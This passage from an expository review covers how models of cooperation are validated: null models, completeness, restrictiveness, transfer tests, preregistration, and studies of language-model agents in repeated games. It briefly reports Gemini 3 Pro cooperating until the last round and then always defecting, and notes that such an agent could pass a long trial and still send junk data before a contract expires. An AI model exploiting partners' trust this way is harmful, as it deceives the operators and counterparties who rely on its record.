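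The null model for this comparison was a population of identical coins, weighted to cooperate at the students' average rate. On the lattice, the coins' distance from the students was 0.085, while the closest simulation, which had 20% random agents, was at 0.081. On the heterogeneous network, the coins were closer to the students (0.074) than Llama 4 on its own (0.091). With shuffled neighbours, Llama 4 was further from the students than the coins were on the lattice (0.136 against 0.125) but closer on the heterogeneous network (0.109 against 0.126).

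The language model did badly, but slightly less badly than these results suggest, because the coins were given the students' average in advance and the model wasn't. The Wasserstein distance between two groups is never smaller than the gap between their averages. On the heterogeneous network, that gap is 0.405 − 0.314 = 0.091, which equals Llama 4's entire distance. Llama 4's standard deviation there is 0.148, much closer to the students' 0.158 than the roughly 0.07 that the coins would produce. The coins scored better because they had the right average, even though they badly understated the differences between individuals.

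On the lattice, the standard deviation among students was two and a half times the roughly 0.068 expected from 51 flips of a coin weighted at 36.8%. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues are therefore mistaken to infer from the coins' good score that independent choices around a common average can largely explain how the students differed. Two models can be equally far from the data for different reasons, so a similar score doesn't make either of them a good description. It is safer to report the average and the spread separately, next to the null model's figures. Completeness, the share of the predictable variation in behaviour that a model captures, already includes a comparison with a null model.

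### Why a change of incentives needs the rule

Suppose 40% of the datasets on a platform are clean, and two models reproduce this figure. In the first, every agent sends clean data with probability 0.4, whatever its partners do. In the second, an agent sends clean data with probability 0.1 + 0.75m, where m is the share of its partners that sent clean data in the previous round. If every agent has the same number of partners, the second model also settles at 40%, because 0.1 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.4.

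Suppose the operator pays a small bonus for clean data, which adds five percentage points to every agent's probability of sending it. In the first model, the share of clean data rises to 45%. In the second, each extra clean dataset also makes the agents that receive it more likely to send clean data, so the share m settles where m = 0.15 + 0.75m, which is 60%. If the operator kept only averages from before the bonus, they fit both models equally well. Records of what each agent did after its partners' moves would distinguish the two models.

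Even those records wouldn't show that the bonus is worth five percentage points. Someone would have to vary the payoffs and observe the effect. Wunder and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their best model, which describes how players respond to contributions but not how they weigh their earnings. When they ran the model on larger simulated networks, average contributions did not depend on how many neighbours each player had. They warn that this result relies on a contributed point bringing the same return however many neighbours share it. If the return varied with the number of neighbours, they would have no basis for predicting players' behaviour.

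A model with a plausible account of people's reasoning might carry over better to new incentives. Wunder and colleagues agree that this seems desirable, but point out that such models also fail when people depart from their assumptions in small ways that turn out to matter. They prefer to run more experiments under a wider range of conditions. This is probably the better advice for a designer with a specific change in mind, since a single experiment with the new payoffs would test the relevant part of the rule directly.

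Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues accept that group-level agreement, such as a matching average, is informative for forecasting a group outcome under conditions close to the original experiment. They ask for evidence on individuals and decision rules when the purpose is to understand how people respond to incentives or interventions.

### Studies that report closer agreement

*Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) reports a much better match between language models and people. It uses an experiment in which more than 500 visitors to a games festival in Barcelona played one-round games. Mutual cooperation always paid 10 points and mutual defection 5, while the payoffs for defecting alone and cooperating alone varied, which made 121 different games. A small Llama model played each game 20 times.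 Its cooperation rates across the games had a correlation of 0.89 with people's and averaged 40%, compared with 48% for people.

A high correlation shows that the model cooperated more in the games where people cooperated more, but the rates could still differ. The study reports an average squared difference of 0.031 and describes this as small compared with the maximum of 1. Its square root gives a typical error of about 18 percentage points per game, which an operator might not consider small.

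The match also took work to obtain. When the researchers asked Llama for a one-letter answer, its choices looked almost random. They rewrote the instructions several times, asked for step-by-step reasoning, and used another language model to discard answers with logical errors. The human pattern appeared clearly only after the last of these steps. They put two other models through the same procedure, and one ended up closer to the Nash equilibrium than to people. The procedure therefore doesn't make every model behave like people, but the good result comes from one model with one carefully developed set of prompts. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues included a version of the same small Llama among their nine models, and it wasn't the closest to the students.

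Cera Palatsi and colleagues aim to match the average in each game and do not claim to simulate individuals. The earlier experimenters had sorted the festival visitors into types, such as the 17% who always cooperated and the 12% with no consistent strategy. The rules they gave for the other types all lead to defection in a Prisoner's Dilemma. If everyone behaved according to type and the inconsistent players cooperated half the time, the average cooperation rate would be 17% + 6% = 23%. A language model that cooperated at random in 23% of its attempts would match that average without behaving like any of the types.

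In *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement*, Cross, Haber and Yamins (2025) try to reproduce differences between individuals. They started with simple agents based on the language model GPT-4o and added components only when the agents failed to behave like people. In their first study, an agent watched one player refuse to share money with another and could pay to punish the selfish player. Without distinct personalities, every agent punished. When the researchers gave the agents 40 invented personalities, only some punished. Those that did were also more trustworthy in a later game, as in the original experiment with people.

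The second study used a public goods game in which players could gossip about each other and, in one version, also vote to exclude someone. The agents from the first study reproduced three of the six effects seen in people. Adding a prompt to think about long-term earnings raised this to five, while adding a prompt to reflect on emotions made the results worse. When gossip was allowed without exclusion, people contributed less over time, but the agents still did not.

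Reproducing five of six effects is a respectable result, but the researchers added the last component because those effects required it, so some of the agreement is calibration. The final agents still passed the tests from the first study, which is better evidence. Cross and colleagues also concede that writing prompts by hand gives them a lot of freedom. An effect counts as reproduced if it has the right direction, a looser standard than matching its size or the variation between people.

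The three studies' results are compatible if their aims are taken into account, though they seem to disagree about whether agents need personalities. Cera Palatsi and colleagues matched group averages without personalities, and a group average may not require any differences between agents. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues found that telling agents they were students, or men or women, made no difference, but a bare label like "student" may contain too little detail to make agents differ. Cross and colleagues needed personalities because an experiment about who punishes and who doesn't can't work if everyone punishes.

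Most simulations of this kind have had less demanding tests. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, reviewed 35 studies that used language-model agents to simulate interacting people. Many relied only on someone's judgment that the agents were believable. In their view, even the most rigorous studies didn't show that the simulation was accurate enough for its intended use. They point out that different mechanisms among individuals can produce the same group pattern. They expect language models to make it harder to identify the right mechanism, because nobody can directly see why a model gave a particular answer.

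That is a strong objection to using these simulations as explanations. It is weaker when a designer only needs to know how agents respond, because the designer can measure responses without understanding what produces them, as Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues did with their curves. The designer still needs to measure them even when the group pattern looks believable. Larooij and Törnberg describe a simulation of Reddit in which agents followed earlier likes and dislikes more strongly than people do. An operator who used such agents to test a rating system for data suppliers would probably overestimate how much a few early ratings would sway real customers.

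## Predicting behaviour in games the model has not seen

A modeller who keeps adjusting a model can eventually match almost any data, including the differences between players and their decision rules. But designers usually want to predict behaviour that nobody has recorded yet, such as what agents will do on a platform that hasn't opened. To find out whether a model can predict such behaviour, the modeller has to test it on behaviour that wasn't used to build it.

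### Held-out data and unknown data

A model overfits when its parameters are fitted to accidents in the calibration data as if they were lasting patterns. For example, an operator could fit a model with a dozen parameters to records from 20 pairs of companies. The model might match those records closely, partly because its parameters were fitted to a week in which one company's server failed, and then predict badly for the 21st pair.

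The usual protection is to test the model on held-out data, which the modeller hasn't used to build or calibrate it. In cross-validation, the modeller splits the data into, say, ten parts, calibrates the model on nine, measures its error on the tenth, and repeats this until each part has been held out once. The average of the ten errors estimates how well the model predicts new data of the same kind.

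An example from *General Social Agents* (Manning and Horton, 2025) shows why "of the same kind" is an important limit. In a dictator game, one person divides a sum of money with another who has no say. Suppose eight people with $20 to divide all give away between $6 and $9. A language model told to pick a random number between 6 and 9 will predict well however the researcher splits these eight offers into training and test sets, but it will be useless when there is only $5 to divide. An instruction such as "you are self-interested but fair" might work for both sums. The researcher can tell the two instructions apart only by testing them on a different game.

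The paper on modelling purposes discussed earlier sets a stricter standard for prediction, which is that the modeller must not know the data at all. Otherwise, a modeller whose model fails on held-out data can revise it and try again, or publish only the version that passed. If a worthless model has a 5% chance of passing by luck, someone who tries 20 independent versions has a 64% chance of finding at least one that passes. The paper cites a re-examination of 40 econometric models, of which 37 failed on new data from the series they were supposed to predict. It attributes these failures to the modellers having fitted their models, knowingly or not, to the held-out data too.

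Researchers can meet the stricter standard by preregistering a study. Before collecting any data, they publish a dated document stating what they will predict, how they will score the predictions and which participants they will exclude. Manning and Horton did this for most of their comparisons. They disclose that they added one, with an established model of strategic reasoning, after readers of an early draft suggested it. Preregistration lets readers see that the researchers chose this comparison after the results were in, though that doesn't make it wrong.

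### How close a model comes to the best possible prediction

An error on unseen data is hard to interpret without knowing how small it could have been. Predicting whether a share price will rise or fall with 55% accuracy would be a remarkable success, while 55% accuracy about the Earth's movements would be a disaster. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, use this comparison to motivate a measure called completeness:

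completeness = (naive error − model error) / (naive error − best achievable error).

The naive error is the error of a null model. The best achievable error is the lowest that any prediction rule could reach with the same information.

Suppose a model states the probability that an agent will send clean data in each exchange. Clean data count as 1 and junk as 0, and the error is the squared difference between the outcome and the stated probability. A null model that always says 0.5 has an error of 0.25. If the model's error is 0.17 and the best achievable error is 0.15, its completeness is

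(0.25 − 0.17)/(0.25 − 0.15) = 0.08/0.10 = 80%.

Perfect prediction is impossible here because agents in the same recorded situation don't all do the same thing. If 82% of them send clean data, the best forecast is 0.82, and its average error is 0.82 × 0.18, or about 0.15. A better theory can't reduce that error unless it uses more information about the agents or the situation. The model removed 32% of the naive error (0.08/0.25), but that figure understates how much of the avoidable error it removed.

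Fudenberg and colleagues estimate the best achievable error with a lookup table. The table has one row for every situation in the data and predicts the average behaviour seen in that situation. They cross-validate it in the same way as the model. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder report the figures for a very small table of this kind for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

| What happened in the previous round | Choices | Share that cooperated |
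|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 59,436 | 96.6% |
| Only the player cooperated | 16,704 | 30.6% |
| Only the co-player cooperated | 16,704 | 33.2% |
| Both defected | 74,624 | 5.2% |
| No previous round | 64,830 | 47.1% |

These rates imply an average squared error of about 0.125, half that of always predicting 0.5. In the first round of a match, the error is still 0.249. Adding the payoffs and the continuation probability to the table would probably lower it, but would also leave fewer choices in each row. With too few, the table overfits and no longer gives a good estimate of the best achievable error.

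Fudenberg and colleagues calculated completeness for well-known models in three areas. Cumulative prospect theory predicts the guaranteed amount of money someone would accept in place of a lottery ticket. In this theory, people give some probabilities too much weight and others too little. The cognitive hierarchy model predicts how people play a game the first time they see it. In this model, some players choose at random, and the others choose the best reply to players who think less far ahead. The models in the third area predict how people imitate a series of coin flips.

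| Task | Naive error | Model error | Lookup table error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valuing lotteries | 103.81 | 67.38 | 65.58 | 95% |
| First play, games with no dominated action | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 68% |
| First play, games with a clear best reply to random play | 0.66 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 97% |
| Imitating coin flips (best model) | 0.25 | 0.2492 | 0.2441 | 14% |

The errors for first play are shares of wrong predictions, and the others are squared errors. No rule based only on the prizes and their probabilities could do much better than prospect theory's error of 67.38, because different people value the same lottery differently. The coin-flip data contain only a small pattern, and the coin-flip model captures little of it.

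The same cognitive hierarchy model is 68% complete for one set of games and 97% complete for another, so completeness depends on the games chosen for the test as well as on the model. It also depends on the null model, since a less accurate one would raise the score. A designer who reads that a model of cooperation is 90% complete should check whether the tested games resemble the interactions on the platform and whether the null model predicted behaviour reasonably well.

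### Models that could fit anything

A complete model may have found a real pattern, or it may be flexible enough to fit any pattern. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (Fudenberg, Gao and Liang, 2020) distinguishes these cases by fitting the model to invented data.

1. Decide which patterns of behaviour are conceivable, for example those in which people prefer more money to less.
2. Generate many data sets at random from the conceivable ones.
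3. Fit the model to each and divide its error by that of the naive model.
4. Average these ratios.

The average is the model's restrictiveness. It is 0 if the model fits every conceivable data set perfectly and close to 1 if it usually does no better than the naive model.

Suppose an operator wants to predict the shares of clean data under short and long contracts, and treats any pair of shares as possible. The naive model predicts 50% for both. A model with one free parameter predicts that the two shares are equal, at whatever level fits best. If the invented shares are 20% and 60%, the best common level is 40%, with an average squared error of 0.04. The naive model's average squared error is (0.09 + 0.01)/2 = 0.05, so the ratio of the first error to the second is 0.8. If the invented shares are 70% and 80%, the ratio is only about 0.04. The average ratio over all possible pairs is 0.5,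 which is the one-parameter model's restrictiveness. A model with a separate free parameter for each contract length can fit any pair perfectly, so its restrictiveness is 0, and its perfect fit to the real shares would not help the operator explain why they differ.

A restrictive model isn't necessarily a good one. The equal-shares model, for example, is quite restrictive and may be wrong. A good model fits the real data much better than it fits invented data. The next table gives both scores for five models. The first two rows cover lotteries, and the others cover first play in games.

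| Model | Free parameters | Completeness | Restrictiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prospect theory | 3 | 95% | 0.29 |
| Prospect theory with probability weighting only | 2 | 91% | 0.49 |
| Cognitive hierarchy | 1 | 44% | 0.92 |
| Noisy best reply to random play | 1 | 73% | 0.93 |
| Cognitive hierarchy with noisy replies | 2 | 73% | 0.82 |

Prospect theory's 95% is less impressive once we know that it averages 71% on invented data. The noisy best reply model is 73% complete on real games, although none of the three game models exceeded 28% on any invented data set. It has probably found something real about how people approach a new game. (The cognitive hierarchy model scores lower here than in the previous table because it has to predict how often people choose each action, not just the most common one.)

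Counting parameters wouldn't have revealed this. Prospect theory is flexible even though it has only three parameters, and two one-parameter models differ greatly in how well they predict.

Both measures assume that the modeller can pick the parameter values that fit best. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) proposes an alternative, probabilistic completeness, for theories that come with a probability distribution over their parameters. A theory scores lower on this measure if many of the parameter values it allows fit badly. This better matches the situation of a designer who needs a forecast before the platform has produced any data to fit.

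### Carrying a model to another setting

Cross-validation within one set of experiments doesn't show how well a model will predict the results of another. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2022) defines a model's transfer error as its prediction error in a new setting after it has been calibrated in a different one. The paper also shows how to calculate a range that will contain this error with a chosen probability. In predicting how people value lotteries, machine-learning algorithms did better than economic models within a setting, but the economic models generalised better to new settings.

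The guarantee for the range holds if the old and new settings are like independent draws from the same pool. If the old settings are laboratory sessions with students, another group of students with another set of lotteries may meet that condition, but a marketplace where companies deploy software is much less likely to.

Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder applied both kinds of test to cooperation. They wanted to predict a session's average cooperation rate from its payoffs, its continuation probability, and the number and lengths of its matches, without using any choices made in that session. Their model has six parameters. The chance that a player cooperates in the first round of a match depends on how far d lies above the risk-dominance threshold, and on the payoffs the player earned in earlier matches after starting with cooperation or defection. In later rounds, the chance depends only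 on what both players did in the previous round.

In the data-swapping game with d = 0.9, which is 0.3 above that threshold, the fitted model predicts that 53% of newcomers will cooperate in the first round. After one ten-round match of unbroken cooperation, a player's chance of starting the next match with cooperation rises to 87%. That chance falls to 44% if the player instead defected against a cooperator and both then defected until the end.

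The next table shows the mean squared errors in predicting average cooperation. For the middle column, the researchers held out whole sessions. For the last column, they sorted the games into five groups by how favourable each game was to cooperation, and predicted each group with models fitted only to the other four.

| Method | Unseen sessions | Unseen kinds of game |
|---|---|---|
| Same cooperation rate for every session | 0.0517 | 0.0885 |
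| Straight line based on the distance from the threshold | 0.0189 | 0.0255 |
| Best machine-learning method | 0.0143 | 0.0235 |
| Learning model | 0.0138 | 0.0177 |

The learning model's typical error is about 12 percentage points for unseen sessions and 13 for unseen kinds of game. Its lead over the best machine-learning method is not significant in either test, though it is close in the second. Moving to unseen kinds of game raised the learning model's error by 28% and the best machine-learning error by 64%, which agrees with what Andrews and colleagues found for lotteries.

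Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder also report the improvement over a constant guess, because they had too little data to estimate the best achievable error. By that measure, the learning model scores higher on unseen kinds of game (80%) than on unseen sessions (73%), but only because the constant guess does much worse on the unseen kinds of game.

Models in which people learn to choose between fixed strategies, such as tit for tat and always defecting, predicted less accurately, with errors of 0.0175 and 0.0191 for unseen sessions. The strategies that are convenient for theorists may therefore not describe how people play.

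A good forecast of the average can also leave a lot of uncertainty about a single platform. When the researchers simulated very long sessions with d only moderately favourable to cooperation, early chance events could push a group towards or away from cooperation. Even after 10,000 matches, the middle 90% of simulated sessions ranged from 0% to 79% cooperation.

### Thirty games from eight experiments

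Nay and Vorobeychik (2016), in *Predicting Human Cooperation*, used a more varied collection of 168,386 decisions in 30 versions of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, from eight sets of experiments. Some versions had a known last round, random payoffs, or a chance that the software would reverse a player's choice. Their model has two regressions, one for the first round of a match and one for all later rounds. They held out each version in turn and predicted the decisions in it from the other 29.

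Given the actual moves of the previous round, the model predicted the next move correctly 86% of the time, compared with 62% for a null model based on average cooperation. The null model was too easy to beat, because people usually repeat their last move. According to the rates in Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder's table, predicting that everyone does so would also be right 86% of the time after the first round. The comparison is rough because the two datasets overlap but aren't the same, but it suggests that the model's accuracy comes more from this habit than from the details of the model.

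In a harder test, the model received only the rules of the held-out game. Simulated players generated the whole history, so an error in the first round could spread to all later ones. The model's root mean squared error for average cooperation was about 13 percentage points, compared with 20 for the null model and 19 for an established learning model. A simpler version that ignored previous moves did slightly better, at 11 points, though the difference wasn't significant. The full model was useful mainly for forecasting how cooperation changed over time, but in four of the 30 games the predicted and actual changes were negatively correlated.

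Holding out one version at a time is also a milder test than it sounds. Eight of the 30 versions come from Dal Bó's 2005 experiments on known and random endings, so when the model was tested on one of these, the other seven were still in the calibration data. Holding out all the games from one laboratory would have shown more about how well the model transfers to another laboratory's games.

### A sample from 883,320 games

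Both of these studies used experiments that others had already published, so neither meets the standard of unknown data. Manning and Horton's study does meet it. They started from a game in which two players each request between 11 and 20 points. Each player receives the points they request, and a player who requests exactly one point less than the other gets 20 extra. The best request depends on how far ahead the other player thinks.

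In one study, researchers wrote prompts that told GPT-4o to reason to different depths, and used data from fewer than 200 people to choose the mixture of prompts that best matched human play. They then tested the mixture on variants of the game. Agents with arbitrary prompts, such as personality types or instructions to always pick a certain number, could match people in one variant but failed in others.

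For the main test, the researchers varied the permitted numbers, the size of the bonus and the rule for winning it, which gave 883,320 different games. Both players could win the bonus in some games, but only one could in others. The researchers drew 1,500 games at random and had 4,500 people play one game each. After exclusions, 4,249 people in 1,490 games remained. The researchers had finalised the agents months before creating these games, so neither the researchers nor GPT-4o could have seen the answers.

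The score is the probability the agents gave to the choices people made, divided by the probability a competing model gave to them.

| Competing model | Average ratio in favour of the agents |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o without special instructions | 3.41 |
| Cognitive hierarchy | 3.02 |
| Nash equilibrium | 2.44 |
| Every option equally likely | 1.81 |

The most important comparison is with the equal guess, in the last row. In a game with ten options, an equal guess gives each a probability of 10%, so a ratio of 1.81 means that the agents typically gave about 18% to the option a person chose. The ratios also imply that the equal guess did better than the other three competitors, so the agents' wide margins over those three are less impressive than they appear. The agents did significantly better than the equal guess under seven of the 11 bonus rules.

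Nobody can say how complete these predictions are, because only about three people played each game and a lookup table would need many more. But the games were sampled at random from a set of 883,320, so the confidence intervals for the average ratios are valid for the whole set. This is a stronger basis for generalising than a researcher's impression that a few chosen games are typical. The intervals don't apply to games outside the set, and every game in it lasted a single round, so the study provides no evidence about reciprocity.

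### When the designer changes the rules

All these tests concern what people do under given rules. A model that fits behaviour under those rules may still be wrong about the effect of changing them, as the earlier example of a bonus for clean data showed. One reason is that agents may have chosen the conditions they are in.

Suppose half the companies on the data-swapping platform are careful and send clean data 90% of the time, and the other half are careless and do so 30% of the time. Contract length does not affect either rate. But 80% of the careful companies choose long contracts, and only 20% of the careless ones do. Clean data then make up 78% of exchanges under long contracts and 42% under short ones. A model that predicts these two figures will pass every held-out test on the platform's records, and it will be 100% complete if contract length is the only information available. If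 the operator makes every contract long, the share of clean data will be 60%, the same as before.

Laboratory data are better in this respect because the experimenter, not the players, sets the continuation probability d. When Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder predict behaviour in games with a different d, their model draws on results from experiments that varied d. These results are evidence about the effects of an intervention, as long as the designer plans to change something the experiments varied, and by a similar amount.

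Nay and Vorobeychik also used their model to advise designers. They simulated thousands of possible games and concluded that the most effective changes are longer expected interactions and a larger gap between what a cooperator earns when the other side cooperates and when it defects. They didn't test the recommended games on people. Some of the simulated games reversed up to half of all choices, but none of the experiments had reversed more than an eighth.

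Nay and Vorobeychik's advice about the gap also shows how a good predictor can mislead someone who acts on it. In the data-swapping game, the gap is 3 points. An operator could widen it to 4 by making mutual cooperation worth 4, which would lower the risk-dominance threshold from 0.6 to 0.4. Making a lone cooperator lose 15, as in the laboratory treatment where almost nobody cooperated, would widen the gap to 18 but raise the threshold to 0.9. Nay and Vorobeychik estimated the gap's effect with the other inputs held constant, but changing one payoff usually changes several inputs.

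Behaviour under a new mechanism, such as a public reputation score, is even harder to predict, because a model fitted to games without reputations has no input for it. Language-model agents can read a description of the new rule and respond to it, but Manning and Horton caution that this does not guarantee good predictions, since no statistical method can do so in an arbitrary new environment without a correct causal model. They can, however, guarantee average performance over a set of games defined in advance. A platform operator could use the same approach by listing the rules under consideration and testing a random sample of them.

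Even a well-tested model of d leaves out the history that agents bring to a real rule change. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder's sessions each kept the same rules throughout, so no group carried experience from one set of rules into another. If the operator raises d to 0.9 on a platform that has been running for a while, the fitted model predicts that 53% of newcomers will cooperate in their first round. It predicts about 15% for a player who has already profited five times by defecting against a cooperator, but the experiments can't show whether that second figure is right.

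## Whether the models describe how language-model agents behave

The experiments described so far tested the formal models on people, sometimes with language models standing in for them. On a platform where language-model agents swap data, those agents are the target system, so what matters is whether they behave as equilibrium and evolutionary models predict, regardless of whether they resemble people. Researchers began testing this by having language models play games for which theory makes a definite prediction.

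### Strategies that language models write

In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) studied which agents would spread if successful ones replaced the others. They didn't ask the language models to choose a move in every round, because earlier research had found that models playing this way miss simple patterns, such as a co-player copying their moves.

1. A language model reads the rules of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and writes a strategy in plain English that is aggressive, cooperative or neutral, as the prompt requests. The researchers collected 25 strategies for each attitude.
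2. ChatGPT-4o turns each strategy into a Python program.
3. The programs play matches of 1,000 rounds with the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0.
4. A simulated population starts with a mix of the three attitudes. Everyone plays everyone else, and for each match a player draws one of the 25 programs for its attitude at random.
5. The simulation picks a player with a probability proportional to its total payoff, and a copy of it replaces a player picked at random. Steps 4 and 5 repeat until only one attitude is left.

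Step 5 is called a Moran process. If payoffs made no difference, each attitude's chance of taking over would equal its starting share, which gives a natural null model. For example, aggressive agents that start as eight of twelve players would take over in two-thirds of the runs.

Willis and colleagues tested OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In May 2026, Zúñiga Bolívar extended the study to four newer models, with 500 runs per condition. The next table covers the simplest prompt, without errors. The payoff lead is how much more a cooperative agent earns than an aggressive one in the first generation, when eight of the twelve players are aggressive. It is calculated from the average payoffs in the two papers.

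| Model | Cooperation between aggressive strategies | Payoff lead of a cooperative agent | Runs won by aggressive agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 30% | 0% | 66% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21% | 22% | 36% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41% | 20% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8% | 39% | 24% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.6% | 52% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 66% | 12% |

"Aggressive" strategies behaved differently depending on which model produced them. Two from Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated 41% of the time and averaged 1.99 points per round, while two from GPT-5.4 Mini cooperated less than 1% of the time and averaged 1.02. Gemini's aggressive strategies were therefore harder to displace, but they did less damage when they took over.

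How often aggressive agents win closely tracks the payoff lead. But the researchers wrote the rule that turns payoffs into takeovers, and nobody observed companies replacing their agents this way, so the match isn't evidence about real platforms. Only the strategies are data on language models. Willis and colleagues found that most cooperative and neutral strategies start by cooperating and then roughly follow tit for tat, which supports one common assumption of evolutionary models.

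Cooperative and neutral agents behave so similarly that it matters little which of them wins. Zúñiga Bolívar reports that when all attitudes started equal, cooperative agents won more runs than either neutral or aggressive agents in ten of twelve combinations of model and prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the simplest prompt is not one of the ten, because neutral agents won four more of its 500 runs than cooperative agents did. Aggressive agents won only 2% of those runs.

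Zúñiga Bolívar also changed step 2 by having each provider's own model turn its strategies into code, so a difference between providers may partly reflect how well their models program. *Not a Monolith*, a follow-up by Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), removes this problem by having GPT-5.4 Mini code the strategies of models from four Chinese laboratories. From an equal start, aggressive agents won between 1% of runs (Qwen3-Max) and 9% (DeepSeek V4 Pro). When a different model recoded a tenth of the strategies, the number of combinations in which cooperative agents led rose from six to nine out of twelve, while the pattern of aggressive wins was more stable.

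Two-player matches favour reciprocity because each agent knows who defected. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, had three newer models write 9,216 strategies for larger groups, with either a selfish or a collective attitude. In one of their three games, every contributed point is doubled and split equally among all n players. A contributor gets back 2/n of each point, or 0.5 in a group of four and about 0.03 in a group of 64. Each player sees only how many others contributed in the last round, so it can't single out a defector. In theory, cooperation is harder to sustain in the larger group. When simulated users copied the settings of agents with higher payoffs, selfish strategies did come to dominate the larger groups, and everyone's payoffs were low.

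### Similar play in competition, different play in cooperation

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), language models chose their moves directly. The study covers 51,906 trials of 38 games, played by 25 models from seven developers. Sixteen mostly cheaper models played each other, themselves and scripted strategies, with five trials per combination. The other nine, all frontier models, played only scripted strategies, with one trial per combination.

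The language models behaved similarly to one another in games of coordination and competition. Their coordination rates had a standard deviation of only 6% of the mean, and Affonso reports that they came close to theoretical benchmarks, for example by bidding what an item is worth to them in auctions where that is the best strategy. In cooperation games, however, their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

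These two averages aren't fully comparable, because the two models faced different co-players, and a reciprocating agent cooperates little if its co-players mostly defect. Comparing how each model responded to the previous move is safer.

| Model | After the co-player cooperated | After the co-player defected | In the last of ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 56.9% |
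| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | below 2.7% |

The prompt gave the number of rounds, so the backward reasoning described earlier predicts defection throughout. GPT-5 Nano came close to this prediction. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in most games until round nine and always defected in round ten. Affonso compares this with a 1982 theory by David Kreps and others, in which players cooperate early on to build a reputation and exploit it at the end. Claude Opus 4.6 fits neither account, since it often cooperated when the co-player could no longer respond. Affonso suggests that Claude may value cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that it may not have reasoned backwards from the last round.

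No single equilibrium model describes all three agents, so the designer of a data-swapping platform would have to find out which kind of agent the platform has. An agent like Gemini 3 Pro could pass a long trial and still send junk data just before a contract expires.

The choice of benchmark also affects whether theory appears to fail. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026), three or four agents repeatedly decide whether to request a unit of a limited resource. Agents that request a unit win if total requests don't exceed capacity, and agents that stay out win if they do. In the null model, each agent independently requests a unit with probability equal to capacity divided by the number of agents. This overloads the system in 26% of rounds with three agents and one unit, and in 31% with four agents and two units. Groups of smaller language models overloaded the system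 in 53.8% of rounds, and groups of larger ones in 72.5%.

However, the coin is set to protect the system, while the researchers told the agents to maximise their own payoffs. With three agents and one unit, requesting wins if neither of the other agents requests, and staying out wins if both do. If every agent requests with probability q, the two options are equally good when (1 − q)² = q², so q is 0.5 and the system is overloaded half the time. The same calculation for four agents and two units gives an overload rate of 57%. The smaller models thus did about as badly as equilibrium predicts for self-interested agents. This match may be a coincidence, because there were only 43 runs, and they differed in settings and in the personalities assigned to agents.

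### Cooperation that doesn't follow the incentives

An agent can match the cooperation rate that theory derives from a game's incentives without responding to those incentives. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, October 2026) distinguishes matching the rate from responding to the incentives in a study of 3,950 games. In each game, six agents start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 units in each of ten rounds. If their contributions total less than 120 units, a catastrophe occurs with probability p and destroys everything they have kept.

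If the agents split the target equally, each contributes 20 units and keeps 20. If nobody contributes, each keeps 40(1 − p) on average, where p is the risk. The two amounts are equal at p = 0.5, so the group does best by contributing nothing when the risk is lower and exactly 120 when it is higher. Contributing nothing is also an equilibrium at any risk below certainty, so low contributions at high risk wouldn't refute the theory. Contributions at zero risk are stronger evidence against it, because they lower the contributor's payoff and help nobody.

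Copies of the same model played ten games together at each risk level. The table shows the average contribution per agent. For the last three columns, the researchers removed normative wording and told each agent that only its own cash payoff mattered.

| | No risk | 10% and 90% risk, averaged | No risk, goal stated | 10% risk, goal stated | 90% risk, goal stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the group | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
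| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 19.9 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.4 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 35.1 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite is the clearest case. Its groups reached the target in every game, almost always with equal contributions, so it would have looked perfect in a test at 90% risk alone. At 10% risk, it did the same and kept 20 units, when contributing nothing would have earned it 36 on average. A very cautious agent might make that choice at 10% risk, but caution can't explain why it also contributed at zero risk. When the goal was stated, only GPT-5.6 Luna contributed little at low risk and the equal share at high risk.

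In separate calls, Huynh and colleagues asked which plan had the higher payoff. Three of the models, Claude, Gemini and GPT, mostly answered correctly and changed their answers as the risk changed, but their contributions hardly changed. A designer therefore can't learn an agent's decision rule by asking it which move is best.

The language models responded somewhat to their partners. Claude and Gemini almost stopped contributing once the outcome was settled, and most models gave less when others gave a lot. But in 1,000 games with scripted partners, a model played the best response only 186 times, and each time the best response was the equal share it tended to contribute anyway.

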